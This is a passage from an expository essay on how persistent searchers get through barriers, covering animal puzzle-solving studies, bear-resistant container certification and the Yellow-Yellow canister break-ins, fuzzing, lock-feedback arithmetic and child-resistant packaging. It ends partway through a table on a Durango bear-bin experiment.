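Captive raccoons had done much better in an earlier study, where 65% solved a puzzle box. Stanton and colleagues think wild raccoons have more reasons not to try. Some of the wild raccoons took food from doors that another raccoon had opened, and experienced adults may have had safer meals elsewhere. Three raccoons that never solved the first box learned to open several latches once the researchers offered an easier one, so failing at one latch didn't mean they were incapable.

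*Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas* (Benson-Amram and Holekamp, 2012) reports a similar result from Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, with a better measure of persistence. The researchers offered 62 hyenas a steel-barred cage, closed by a sliding bolt, with about two kilograms of raw meat inside that the hyenas could see and smell. Over 417 trials, nine of them got the meat out.

The researchers counted how many of five kinds of action each hyena used: biting, digging, flipping the box, investigating it, and pushing or pulling it. Hyenas that used more kinds in their first trial were more likely to eventually succeed (P = 0.031), as were hyenas that were less wary of the new object (P = 0.042). Those that worked longer before giving up also did slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.16).

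The hyenas that never opened the box kept up their effort from one trial to the next, and the range of actions they tried did not change. They were persistent but probably lacked the one action needed to open the box.

Captivity helped hyenas as well. According to Live Science's *Captive Hyenas Beat Wild Peers in Puzzle Solving*, 14 of 19 captive hyenas opened the same box, all on their first attempt, while only two of the nine successful wild hyenas opened it on their first. Benson-Amram thought the captive animals did better because they were more willing to tackle the problem and explore, not because they had extra time or energy. If bears are similar, captivity itself may add to the advantage the test bears get from training.

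A later hyena study shows that extra tries can quickly stop helping. In *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts*, Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick (2020) used a steel box with four doors, each of which needed a different action. Of 72 hyenas, 23 opened at least one door. Most of the 23 succeeded in their first trial, and none needed more than four trials.

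The other 49 hyenas had 376 trials between them. Each had at least five, so about 180 of those trials came after the hyena had failed four times, and none succeeded. At least 12 of 72 hyenas (17%) got in on the first trial, but after four failures the chance per trial was probably below 2%. The 17% is somewhat too high because the researchers left out hyenas that failed and took part in fewer than five trials, but that can't explain such a large drop.

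This is the pattern of the weak and strong containers, except that here the box stayed the same and the animals differed. The researchers also kept testing after new solvers had stopped appearing. They put the box out about 121 times in each of four clans, and on average the last new solver had appeared by the 90th trial.

Possums gave the opposite result. Harris, Wat and colleagues (2023), in *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused*, left boxes of sultanas with lift-up or sliding lids for 25 wild brushtail possums on a university campus in Sydney. Possums that spent a larger share of their first visit engaged with the box were more likely to open it (P = 0.002), but the number of different actions they tried made no difference to success. Possums that kept switching between actions took longer to open the boxes with lift-up lids.

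The possums' puzzles were much easier, which probably explains most of the contrast. The possums succeeded on nearly three-quarters of their first attempts. If nearly every animal already knows how to lift a lid, a wider range of actions helps little, and success depends on working at the puzzle. The measure of persistence may also be somewhat circular. A visit ended as soon as the possum got in, so a possum that failed had more time to look around or groom itself, which lowered its score.

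Studies of other species disagree on whether persistence is the best predictor of success at puzzles. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin’s finches* found that birds that directed a higher proportion of their contacts in each trial at the puzzle's mechanisms needed fewer trials to get in. This measure of persistence was the only candidate trait that helped explain the differences. *Innovation, Inhibition and Flexibility in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)* found that exploratory diversity was the best predictor, as studies of marmots and bat-eared foxes had. It also cites work on Asian elephants in which persistence was the better predictor.

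In *Exposure to humans and task difficulty levels affect wild raccoons learning*, Lazure and Weladji (2024) found no evidence that either trait mattered. They tested 67 raccoons in three Québec parks over 331 trials, using a latched box and a sliding tube. The chance of success rose by about 4% with each trial, but only in the areas of the parks with campsites and dumpsters. Raccoons that returned the next summer, nearly a year later on average, did about as well as they had when they left off.

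Lazure and Weladji measured persistence as the number of times a raccoon approached the puzzle in a night. A raccoon that worked for half an hour without leaving scored one, while a raccoon that wandered off and returned six times scored seven. The hyena researchers would have compared the two animals by minutes of work, perhaps reversing their ranking. Some of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from measuring persistence differently. The rest may come from the difficulty of the puzzles, though the Québec raccoons don't fit that explanation neatly, since they had one easy puzzle and one hard one.

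### Are bears tireless or unintelligent?

The captive bears that test containers lose interest in metal products, a problem IGBC calls "testing fatigue". According to Chaney in *Outdoors Tech*, Scott Jackson of the US Forest Service told a meeting that when a metal box was bolted to the ground and the bears couldn't tip it or knock it around, they licked off the bait and left it alone.

Chelsea Davis, who manages the Bear Center in Pullman, told The Daily Evergreen that her male bears tend to walk away from anything that takes more than five minutes. To keep bears working, she packs containers with something smelly, something noisy and something that leaks, such as honey water, which gives them a small reward as they work. A bear that gets in receives an extra treat, which encourages it to keep trying next time.

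When one bear gets bored, staff let another take over, so the hour on a certificate could in principle be five minutes each from twelve bears. Twelve bears bring more kinds of attack than one, which makes them better at finding a weakness that needs an unusual action. Zuri, one of the Pullman bears, has found a few weak points by hurling containers against hard objects, which the others don't do. But a bear that leaves after five minutes has little time to learn from its mistakes, so a single patient bear may be better at finding a weakness that takes practice.

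The bears may also have learned when to give up. Over the years they have opened many coolers but no steel boxes, so it is reasonable for them to walk away from a steel box. A wild bear without that experience might keep trying for longer. It can also leave and come back the next night, as food-conditioned bears do. A bear is therefore not tireless at a single box, but it comes fairly close over the weeks it may spend returning to a campground.

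It would also be wrong to call bears unintelligent. Davis told the Billings Gazette (*Bear burnout*) that bears start with brute force, but before long "you just see them stare at it and start picking it up", which she took as a sign of great intelligence. She also said that when bears pump on a container, they concentrate on any spot that flexes and push harder there until it cracks.

The repeater would also push where the wall gives, without needing to know why it gives. The staring is harder to interpret, because the bear might be inspecting or just taking a break. Kio's falling times are good evidence of learning and memory. According to AP, a student's experiment at the same centre found that some grizzlies, though not all, could use primitive tools, so at least some bears can do more than bite and push.

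None of this shows that a bear understands a latch. A better test of understanding would be to give Kio a cooler with the latch in a new place and see whether she goes straight to it. On present evidence, test bears make repeated attempts, with a wide range of actions and a good memory, but have limited patience. A certificate is therefore best read as evidence that a container resists adversaries of that kind.

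### Fuzzing

Software testers have built something much closer to the random searcher. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program masses of random or randomly altered input, such as damaged image files, and watching for crashes, because a crash may point to a flaw that an attacker could use. A fuzzer runs for as long as its operator chooses, unaffected by hunger, fear or boredom, so researchers can change its persistence and leave everything else alone.

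Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what extra persistence achieves. If a random input has a chance p₁ of hitting the first flaw, p₂ of hitting the second and so on, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the repeated-tries formula, 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n, summed over all the flaws.

Suppose a program has flaws that each input has a 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on chance of triggering. A fuzzer will find an average of 2.7 of them after 1,000 inputs and 3.7 after 10,000. Each further tenfold increase in inputs finds about one more flaw.

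Böhme and Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years' worth of processor time. Finding each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines, but adding machines made it much faster to find flaws that a fuzzer could already find. With 512 times the computing power, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to find flaws that had taken one machine five hours and 40 minutes.

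The researchers estimated the times for 512 machines by dividing the times from real runs by 512, which assumes that machines can work together without overhead. The speed-up for known flaws is therefore built into the method. The rising effort needed to find new flaws is a real finding, because it depends on how the discoveries were spread over the hours of the original runs.

The rule holds only if some flaws are far rarer than others. Böhme and Falk compare fuzzing to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to get than the last. But if all the cards were equally common, a collector with 99 of 100 would need about 100 more purchases, on average, to get the last one. The number of purchases needed multiplies with each new card only if some cards are a thousand or a million times rarer than others. The researchers say that their rule fails when all flaws are equally likely.

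A slow period in a search doesn't prove that little is left to find, either. When one fuzzer ran for 90 days on libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, the amount of code it reached rose unexpectedly partway through and then grew along a new trend. Perhaps one lucky input had opened up code that the fuzzer could not reach before. Similarly, a container that has held for a long time could start to fail if a bear happened on a new method and kept using it.

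Most modern fuzzers are not purely random. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that a grey-box fuzzer gets feedback on which parts of the code an input reached, which lets it work gradually deeper into the program. This makes it a repeater, whereas a white-box fuzzer analyses the program and calculates which inputs would lead down each path, which is at least a narrow kind of understanding.

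The repeaters gain a great deal from sharing their discoveries. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 grey-box fuzzers that each kept their discoveries to themselves did little better than 32 random ones. They did far better when all of them could build on every useful input at once. Bears that learn by watching each other gain a similar advantage, but only from the bears around them.

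Security researchers who read the results replied that improving the fuzzer would be better than adding machines. One pointed out that the difficulty of finding a flaw isn't fixed, since a better method can cut the effort by orders of magnitude. Likewise, p in all the calculations above depends on both the searcher and the barrier, so a figure measured with one kind of searcher may be useless for another.

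For example, a flaw in FFmpeg, video software that most browsers and streaming services use, went unnoticed for 16 years, even though automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times (PiunikaWeb, 2026, citing Anthropic). Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released, then supplied working fixes.

Running a faulty line of code isn't enough to expose the flaw if the damage also requires a particular combination of data. If the five million runs were independent and none triggered the flaw, the chance of triggering it was below about one in 1.7 million per run, at 95% confidence. That is a very strong result by the standards of a bear test, but it applies only to inputs like the ones those tools produced. A searcher that can read the code doesn't have to wait for a triggering input to turn up by chance.

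## Latches that owners can open and searchers cannot

An adversary can get through a barrier quickly without understanding it, but only if it gets *feedback* and its progress lasts. Feedback is any sign that an attempt has partly worked, such as a flexing wall or a clicking latch. Progress lasts when each attempt can start where the previous one stopped. A good latch prevents at least one of these, but the owner still has to be able to open it, often in the dark and in a hurry.

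### What feedback is worth

A bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign of progress before it opens, a thief who never repeats a combination needs about 500 tries on average.

If the lock is badly made and each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief can turn one wheel until it clicks, leave it there and start on the next. Each wheel takes 5.5 tries on average, so all three take about 16. The lock still has 1,000 combinations, and the thief knows no more about how locks work than before.

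| Wheels | Average tries if only the full combination gives a sign | Average tries if each wheel gives a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 500.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 5,000.5 | 22 |
| 6 | 500,000.5 | 33 |

At five seconds a try, a silent six-wheel lock would hold for about a month on average, and one that clicks when a wheel reaches its correct position would hold for less than three minutes. An extra wheel makes the silent lock ten times harder to open but adds only five or six tries on the clicking one, so a maker who responds to thefts by adding a wheel to a clicking lock achieves very little. On a three-wheel clicking lock, a thief who could turn all the wheels at once and hear each one separately would need only about eight tries.

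Misleading feedback helps the owner, but less than no feedback does. If each wheel clicked at the correct digit and at two wrong ones, the thief could find all the clicks in 30 tries and would then have 27 combinations left, which would take about 14 more tries on average. The total of about 44 is nearly three times as many as before but still less than a tenth of the 500 needed without feedback.

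Real safes can have a mild form of this weakness. Blaze's paper on safecracking describes how skilled technicians open some combination locks without drilling. They measure slight differences in how the parts inside touch, and use them to work out each wheel's number separately, so the lock's million or so nominal combinations give much less protection.

Feedback helps a searcher far less when it loses its progress. Suppose a door has three bolts, and each try has a one in ten chance of drawing the next one. If drawn bolts stay drawn, opening the door takes 30 tries on average. If any failed try makes all the bolts spring back, the searcher needs three successes in a row, which takes 1,110 tries on average.

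An animal can remember how it drew a latch's bolts even after they spring back. The raccoons in Québec that returned to a puzzle after nearly a year did about as well as when they had left off. Resetting the container every night therefore removes only part of such an animal's progress. It is safer to design the latch so that the animal learns nothing useful from its attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to any set of barriers. The numbers of tries needed for each barrier add up if an adversary can pass the barriers one at a time and notice each success, but they multiply if it has to pass them all in a single attempt and gets no sign of partial success. Two barriers that would each take 1,000 tries take about 2,000 in sequence and about a million jointly.

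This assumes that the barriers take unrelated actions to defeat. If one action defeats both, the second barrier adds almost nothing in either arrangement. The number of latches on the lid also doesn't matter if a heavy blow splits the canister's wall.

The push-and-turn cap on a medicine bottle opens only when somebody presses and turns it at the same time. Many of these caps click when turned without being pressed. The click sounds like progress, but it doesn't help a child work out how to open the bottle.

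### Yellow-Yellow

In the eastern High Peaks of the Adirondacks, where New York State requires campers to use canisters, some campers found that a bear had emptied theirs. Nearly all the reports involved the BearVault, a clear plastic canister with a screw-on lid. To unscrew the lid, a person had to press in a small tab. The same brand had withstood test bears at the Folsom zoo and grizzlies of up to 1,000 pounds in Yellowstone, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Trailspace's *Adirondack Bear "Yellow-Yellow" Defeats BearVault 500* (2009).

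The black bear in the Adirondacks was a shy female called Yellow-Yellow, after the colour of her two ear tags. She weighed about 125 pounds, according to Seven Days, so strength can't explain why she succeeded where much bigger animals had failed.

BearVault's explanation, which appears in a hikers' forum thread, Payne's *2012 PCT Community Perpetual Bear Canister Loan Program*, is that in 2007 one or more bears at a campsite called Marcy Dam learned to press in the tab with a canine tooth, unscrew the lid past the lock and take it off. Jamie Hogan, the company's president, later told the magazine Adirondack Life, in an account Gizmodo reprinted, that a bear concentrated more closely on the latch each time she succeeded, and by late that summer knew exactly how to open the canisters.

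A bear can learn to open a canister without understanding screw threads. It closely resembles the repeater, the imaginary searcher that keeps doing whatever seemed to help. A bear that bites a canister all over will sometimes bite the tab. If the lid then turns a little further than usual, that is feedback, and the food inside is a very strong reason to bite the same place next time.

However, the account comes from the maker, and nobody had watched her closely. Gizmodo explains that people worked out her method from tooth marks on the canisters she had opened. The marks are good evidence that she pressed the tab with a tooth, but weaker evidence about how her attention changed over the summer, unless somebody compared early canisters with late ones.

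BearVault responded in 2008 with a two-tab lid that Adirondack Explorer compared to an industrial child-proof lid. A camper had to press one tab, turn the lid until the second tab stopped it, then press that tab and turn again. When the company tested the lid in June and July at Marcy Dam and nearby Lake Colden, the bear pressed one tab with an incisor, rotated the lid, pressed the other tab and opened the canister. Hogan told Adirondack Explorer that the bear could open a BearVault "as quickly as a hiker".

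The lock calculation suggests that this result, which the company called surprising, should have been expected. The bear could work on the two tabs one at a time, because pressing the first moved the lid, and the lid stayed in its new position while she worked on the second. The second tab needed the same action as the first, so she had already learned most of the solution on the older lid. The new lid was like a clicking lock with one more wheel, set to the same digit as the wheel before it.

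A joint barrier, such as a lid that turns only while two widely separated tabs are both pressed, might have stopped the bear, because she had only one mouth to press them with. It might also have stopped a camper with cold or arthritic hands.

Yellow-Yellow may not have been unusually clever. Ben Tabor, a wildlife technician who tracked her, didn't think she was smarter than most bears and said that "she's had more time to learn". Some bears in the High Peaks lived off campers' food all summer, and Ed Reed, a state wildlife biologist who had handled Yellow-Yellow three times, told Seven Days that they had nothing better to do than "sit and fiddle" with a canister.

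She had learned other things too. Over about six years, people had trapped, drugged or collared her or fired rubber buckshot at her about eight times, and Adirondack Explorer reports that she kept away from Tabor's scent. But her skill with canisters seems to have been narrow. In 2009 the state said it had no problems with other makers' canisters if they were in good condition and used properly. Either those latches were impossible for her to work, or what she had learned about one latch didn't help her with another. Both explanations fit a learned trick better than a general understanding of latches.

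In 2009 the state blamed the canister break-ins on one bear, Yellow-Yellow. Its spokesman pointed out that none had happened in places where she wasn't. By 2011 Reed knew of break-ins at two places on the same night, so at least two bears were opening canisters. A hunter shot Yellow-Yellow in October 2012, when she was about 20, according to Seven Days.

The break-ins continued after her. Almost six years later, the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation told campers in its *DEC Adirondack Outdoor Recreation Bulletin* (2018) that BearVaults were "not effective" and that bears had consistently defeated them in the Eastern High Peaks. According to Hallock's *From selection to storage*, the department also warns that black bears have "regularly defeated" clear plastic canisters. The Adirondack Mountain Club tells hikers not to use a BearVault in the High Peaks. The club sells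 and rents a rival canister, but its advice agrees with the state's.

How other bears learned to open them is less clear. Daria Stacy, the club's outdoor skills coordinator, told Hallock that one bear worked out the trick and that bears then taught it to their young. Reed doubted this, because most cubs leave their mother before their second winter and would have seen her open only a few canisters. Other bears could have watched her, or found the trick themselves, as she did.

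Some of the later break-ins may not have involved Yellow-Yellow's method. A camper commenting on the Adirondack Explorer article had heard from a ranger that bears were breaking the lids, and Stacy complained that the BearVault is less durable than other models. The state's warnings are sound advice about what to carry, but they are poor evidence that the method spread because they don't distinguish canisters that bears opened from those they smashed.

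Both two-tab models, the BV450 and the BV500, were still on the Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee's *Certified Products List* (2025) in July 2025. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the certificate covers an hour of attack by captive grizzlies, and New York has no grizzlies. But an hour's test can't show much about what a bear will learn over several summers with a fresh supply of canisters every weekend, as Yellow-Yellow had.

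The canister rule also remained effective despite one vulnerable latch. Adirondack Explorer reports that complaints about bears in the High Peaks fell from 375 in 2005, when the rule began, to 61 in 2008, and most of the 61 came from people who weren't using canisters. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Protecting bears and people in the Adirondacks* reports a lasting fall in conflicts of over 70%.

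### How easy barriers prepare a searcher for hard ones

Yellow-Yellow encountered the one-tab lid before the two-tab lid. If she had encountered them in the opposite order, she might never have opened either. One bear can't show whether the order mattered, but zoologists and microbiologists have run experiments in which a searcher encountered an easier version of a problem before or alongside the harder one.

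After testing wild raccoons in Laramie on a box with 24 bolted doors, Stanton and colleagues gave them a similar-looking box with four kinds of latch and six doors for each kind. The latches were the sliding bolt from the first box, a bolt that pulled down, a rod that the raccoon had to remove from an eyelet, and a swivel that turned up or down. The swivel was probably the easiest. In their last few visits, the successful raccoons usually opened a swivel door first, and they opened 217 swivel doors in all, compared with 128 rod doors.

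Seven of the 31 raccoons learned to open more than one latch. Three of them had been present during the earlier trials without ever mastering the sliding bolt, but now learned to open it, along with the swivel and the pull-down bolt. Stanton and colleagues suggest that these raccoons succeeded early with the swivel, and that the food then motivated them to work on the harder latches.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but three animals is a small sample, and no comparison group got extra nights with only the hard latch, so the three might have learned the sliding bolt anyway with more time. The order in which the raccoons learned the latches favours the explanation, since five of the seven successful raccoons mastered the swivel first, some of them even though they already knew the sliding bolt.

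Bacteria allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can remove the easy steps. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) built a dish of 120 by 60 centimetres and filled it with jelly in which bacteria could swim and grow. The ends contained no antibiotic. The next band towards the middle contained slightly more than the bacteria could normally survive, and the bands after it contained roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much.

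The *E. coli* spread to the edge of a band and stopped. After a while, a mutant that could tolerate the dose appeared at the edge, and its descendants fanned out across the band to the next one. The bacteria reached the middle in less than two weeks. When Baym and colleagues made them go directly from no antibiotic to a high dose, the bacteria generally failed to cross.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that surviving the highest dose takes three mutations, each found in one cell in ten million. With an intermediate band for each mutation, the population needs about ten million cells at each stage, or 30 million in total, which would weigh about 30 micrograms. Without the bands, a single cell must have all three mutations by chance, which would take about 10²¹ cells, or roughly a thousand tonnes of bacteria.

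The bacteria in this experiment keep their progress because survivors pass on their mutations, though no single bacterium learns anything. The only feedback is that some bacteria survive and find fresh food on the other side. This is enough for the population to get through a barrier a thousand times too strong for its ancestors, as long as the barrier gets stronger in steps.

The bacteria that led the advance didn't have to be the most drug-resistant. They only had to be at the edge of a band and just resistant enough to spread into the next one. Baym and colleagues found highly resistant mutants trapped behind less resistant ones that had reached fresh territory first.

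Bears in the High Peaks faced a similar series of steps. Campers used to hang food bags from branches, and bears learned to pull them down. Campers at Marcy Dam could also hang bags from a long cable across a creek, but a hiker commenting on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier recalled trailhead photographs of bears climbing out along the cable and retrieving the food. Canisters with one tab came next, then canisters with two. Each change was a sensible response to the previous failure, but it also gave the bears a problem only slightly harder than one they had already solved, with food as the reward.

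The steps can't be the whole explanation, because bears elsewhere in North America encountered the same lids and BearVault said that none of them had opened one. The bears around Marcy Dam also had a lot of practice, because many people camped there in a small area.

If small improvements train the adversary, one large change may be better than several small ones. But a maker who waits until it has a much better lid leaves customers with the bad one, and the bears go on practising on it.

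### Shape, grip, signs and crumbs

The most reliable way to stop a searcher is to use a latch that it is physically unable to open. IGBC requires this of latches on the metal products it certifies from drawings. Its rules describe one acceptable design in detail, and makers have used it on dumpsters for more than two decades.

The latch in this design is a paddle under a metal hood. The hood's opening is 3¾ to 4 inches wide but only 1 to 1¼ inches high, so a person can slide a flat hand in but a bear can't get its paw under. The paddle sits at least two inches inside. A metal guard at least 1½ inches high stands 1½ to 2 inches in front of the opening and extends at least half an inch past the hood on each side. A person can reach over the guard and then in under the hood, but the guard blocks a bear from pushing its muzzle or paw straight at the opening.

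A latch like this works because a bear can't perform the action that opens it, so the mechanism can be simple and needn't be secret. Even a bear that had watched people open it all summer would have to attack some other part of the container.

Exclusion by shape works only if the designer has thought of every part of the animal's body. BearVault's tab was too small and awkward for a paw, but a tab that a fingertip can press is also about the right size for a tooth. IGBC's rule covers teeth and tongues as well as paws and claws, but not a bear that uses a stick. The shape also has to suit the species, since a raccoon could reach under a hood that stops a grizzly. One of Schneier's readers described park bins that solve this by combining shape with force. The lever sits about two inches inside an opening too small for a bear, and it is too heavy for a raccoon to push.

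Leaving nothing to grip protects the body of the container in much the same way. A bear that can hook a claw under a rim or close its jaws around an edge can use its weight as well as its muscles. The Adirondack Mountain Club's *Garcia Bear Canister* describes the canister the club sells as having smooth sides and rounded edges, so that bears have "nothing to grip onto". REI's *BearVault BV450 Jaunt Bear Canister* similarly describes a wide, round and slippery canister that reduces leverage for jaws and paws. The two canisters differ more in their latches. A camper opens the Garcia by turning its steel latches with a coin or a screwdriver, tools that a bear doesn't have.

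Owners can undo the benefit of a canister's smooth surface by leaving it in a carrying case or strapped to a backpack. Hallock reports that the state advises removing any case or straps at night, since a bear can use them to drag the canister away. The bear can then work on it with nobody there to scare it off.

A container should also give an animal no sign that it has partly succeeded. The bears at Pullman push harder wherever a wall flexes, so a stiff wall is harder to break and also gives them no clue about where to push. A latch should feel the same to an animal whether its bite is nearly right or completely wrong. A lid with several catches shouldn't move at all until the last one is free. The lid of the two-tab BearVault turned part of the way after one tab was cleared, which is the kind of sign an animal needs in order to repeat what worked.

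A click or a visible gap helps a camper check that the lid has locked, but it could also help a bear work out how to open it. Campers do need the check, because they sometimes fail to lock the lid fully. *Not bear- or idiot-proof* (Skurka) describes a 2012 case in which a bear got into a canister after the owner had fastened only one of its three clasps. The best sign is one that a person can read and a bear can't, such as two printed arrows that line up when the lid is fully closed.

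The remaining rule is that a container should give no partial reward. A bear that gets a few crumbs through a crack learns that the container produces food, so it has a reason to continue even if it is no nearer to opening the lid. Staff at Pullman use leaking honey water to keep test bears working, but a camper wants a bear to give up. IGBC's quarter-inch limit on most holes therefore makes sense, although IGBC doesn't guarantee that certified products won't leak small amounts of food.

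The smell of food is a partial reward that no rigid container fully prevents. It doesn't feed the bear, but it shows that food is there. This may be one reason a bear that has opened one canister will spend a long time on the next.

### The limit set by the owner

A container has to keep bears out but still open for people, who may be tired, careless or in a hurry. If it only had to keep bears out, the best design would be a welded steel box with no lid.

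In the 1980s Yosemite installed armoured garbage cans that people opened by swinging a latch and aligning two parts of a handle. Schneier (2006), in *Human/Bear Security Trade-Off*, used them to illustrate a general problem in security. If the cans were too complicated, people couldn't open them. He attributes to a park ranger the remark that there is "considerable overlap" between the smartest bears and the dumbest tourists. One reader looked for the original source and couldn't find it, so the line may be folklore.

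Schneier's explanation depends less on intelligence. He says people are smart but impatient, while bears are dumb but tenacious and will spend hours on the problem. One reader estimated that a person will spend about ten seconds. If a bear will spend an hour, it has 360 times as long, so a latch that relies only on difficulty would have to be hundreds of times harder for bears than for people. Adding complexity makes the latch harder for both, and people are likely to give up sooner.

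A designer therefore has to find an action that people can do easily and bears can't do at all, such as sliding a flat hand under a hood or turning a coin. Two of Schneier's readers suggested a combination lock with the combination printed beside it. This wouldn't stop a thief, but it might work very well against bears, because they can't read. Even a lock with only 1,000 combinations would take a bear a long time if it gave no sign of progress before it opened, and most bears would have no reason to turn the wheels.

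A reader who claimed to work for the park service replied that parks had already tried combination locks, and that within two days somebody always jammed the lock open or failed to lock it again. This is only a blog comment, but the figure of 500 tries does apply only when somebody has locked the lock. If people leave it open one day in ten, a bear that checks once a day will get in after ten days on average, however many wheels the lock has.

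Another reader recommended a bin that closes itself, like a mailbox. A drum rotates to take the garbage, then rotates back to drop it into a locked compartment. The bin stays secure without anyone having to remember to fasten a latch. People may still not use it, though. A reader in Amsterdam described street containers that work in much this way and said there were always a few bags lying beside them.

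The most important user of a fully automated garbage cart is the truck that empties it. Hoods and coin slots don't help here because they require hands. The latch has to open when the truck turns the cart upside down but stay shut when a bear does, so it has to respond to a difference in how they turn it.

IGBC's truck test is fairly lenient, because a cart passes if it opens on at least four of five lifts. A cart that opens on 80% of lifts would have about a 74% chance of passing, and one that opens on half would have about a 19% chance. With weekly collection, a cart that opens on 80% of lifts would be left full about ten times a year. Householders may well respond by propping the lid open, which defeats the latch.

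The allowance of one failure in five therefore gives makers some room to favour resistance to bears over convenience. It may be too generous, because the test counts a lid that fails to open as a minor fault for the truck crew. If the cart isn't emptied, a bear might later get at rubbish in an overfull cart or in a bag left on the ground.

Child-resistant packaging has the most systematic answer to this problem. Under the US rule 16 CFR 1700.20, testers give each package to children, who should be unable to open it, and to adults, who should be able to. The rule sets a pass mark for both groups. The children are between 42 and 51 months old. Testers recruit them in groups of 50, up to 200 in total, and stop once the result is clear.

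The children work in pairs and have five minutes to open the package. Any child who hasn't opened it then watches a tester open it without explaining how, and gets another five minutes. The tester also tells children who haven't yet tried using their teeth that they may. In a test of the full 200 children, the package passes if at least 85% fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% haven't opened it by the end.

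The demonstration makes this test more informative than an hour of bear contact in one respect, because it shows how well the package holds once the adversary has seen the solution. A cap that is only puzzling will fail in the second five minutes, while a cap that needs more strength or coordination than a small child has will still pass. If BearVault had been able to test its two-tab lid on bears that already knew how to press a tab, it would have discovered the problem before selling the lid. Instead, Yellow-Yellow, a bear that already knew how, exposed the problem in the summer of 2008.

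The adult panel has 100 people aged 50 to 70. They get five minutes to follow the printed instructions to open and reclose the package, then one minute to do it again. At least 90% must succeed. In the 1990s, regulators replaced a panel aged 18 to 45 with this older one because people who struggle with a cap tend to leave it off, which lets children get at the contents.

The 90% pass mark for adults is a little easier to meet than it sounds. People who fail the five-minute test also try two ordinary packages, and if they can't open those either, the testers don't count them. So the 90% is measured without the people with the weakest hands, who may also be the most likely to need medicine.

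A package can meet both standards without being child-proof. One young child in five may open it within ten minutes, and one older adult in ten may be unable to open it at all. The standards are a compromise between two groups whose abilities overlap, and they set how many failures are allowed in each group.

IGBC publishes no such numbers for campers. Its hood dimensions leave room for a human hand, and its truck test protects garbage haulers, but its protocol doesn't test whether tired hikers can open and close a canister within a minute. Makers learn that from their customers. When BearVault launched the BV ONE canister, BearVault's owner told Outdoor Sportswire that the public wanted something lighter, more versatile and easier to open. The new model has "soft-touch buttons and smooth threading", and IGBC has certified it. Certification means the canister passed a test meant for grizzlies,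 but that test doesn't show how the softer buttons would fare against a black bear that has already learned to press canister buttons with a tooth.

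## How certified containers fail in use

A *field failure* is a breach of a certified container in ordinary use. At the test centres, staff lock the container, choose the bears and stop the clock if a bear takes it into water. At a campsite, the owner may be tired or working in the dark when closing the lid, and any bear can carry or roll the container anywhere. Some containers fail because people misuse them, and others because bears attack in ways the test leaves out. A successful way of opening a container can also spread from one animal to others, so an unchanged container may become less secure over the years.

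### Unlocked, open and overfull

Yosemite requires backpackers to keep their food in canisters. Skurka, who writes about backpacking, published a list of 199 incidents involving bears and backpackers' food there between July 2012 and July 2017. The National Park Service confirmed that the list was genuine. For every canister that failed, bears several times got food that people had left in an unattended pack or tent, hung in a tree, buried or left out overnight.

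Canister failures were mostly due to human error. Bears got into at least ten canisters that their owners hadn't locked. In July 2013, for example, a camper screwed a lid on but stopped before it clicked past the locks, and a bear opened the canister without breaking it and ate the food. Other people had more food than their canisters could hold. A scout troop with 14 canisters hung the extra food from a tree, and a bear took five to ten pounds of it. In August 2015, hikers who were cooking soup backed away from a bear and left a canister open, and the bear gripped it by the opening and carried it off.

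These mistakes also affect campers who lock their canisters. Skurka writes that Yosemite's bears will try to twist the lids off BearVaults and prise the lids off other makes because this has worked before. If one canister in 20 is unlocked, a bear that tries 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one meal, which may be enough to keep it trying.

Few canisters broke when people used them properly. Skurka found one such case for BearVault and none for the Bearikade, a carbon-fibre model. The Garcia failed most often, but it was also the most common rental. The park reduced failures in its rental fleet by following the maker's updated maintenance advice. Some failures were structural. In August 2012 a bear broke the hardware that held the lid on the Lighter1, a certified canister, and two years later another bear threw a canister about until it popped open.

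The list can show how canisters fail but not how often, because it depends on people choosing to report and leaves out the canisters that held. The true number of incidents may be much larger. One of Skurka's readers watched a bear lift his Garcia canister over its head and smash it on the rocks. He and his companions shouted and banged pots for 20 minutes before the bear left. The canister survived, and he never reported the incident.

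It probably understates human error, too. The scout leader's citation required him to appear in court, so campers who have broken the rules have a good reason to keep quiet, unlike those whose rented canisters broke. Some people will also wrongly believe they locked a lid.

### What happened when a city handed out locking bins

*Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) includes a comparison group, which the Yosemite list lacks. The experiment took place in Durango, Colorado, a city of about 18,000 people where bears often raid household garbage. The researchers picked two pairs of neighbouring areas, one in the north of the city and one in the south, and randomly chose one area in each pair to get new bins.

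The team monitored all four areas for two summers. In 2013 it began giving every home in the two chosen areas a free bear-resistant bin, 1,110 in all, and it kept monitoring for four more summers. Residents had to fasten two latches by hand, because the team couldn't bulk-buy certified self-locking bins that worked with the city's equipment. Staff also visited these homes every July to remind people to lock their bins, and left warnings on bins with garbage strewn around them. The experiment tested bins, reminders and enforcement together, so the team couldn't separate their effects.

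On collection mornings from July to September, staff patrolled every street and alley between five and seven o'clock and recorded each home where an animal had got into the garbage. They assumed it was a bear because the animal had usually knocked over a large bin and dragged out the bags. Once a month they checked a sample of blocks to see how many homes had locked the bin or put it out of sight. In areas with free bear-resistant bins, 71% of homes had done so, compared with 51% elsewhere, but the remaining 29% in those areas still left their garbage within a bear's reach.

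Even so, Johnson and colleagues found that strewn garbage was 60% less common in the areas with new bins, after adjusting for differences in natural food and between the two sides of the city.

| | Incidents a year, 2011–12 | Incidents a year, 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
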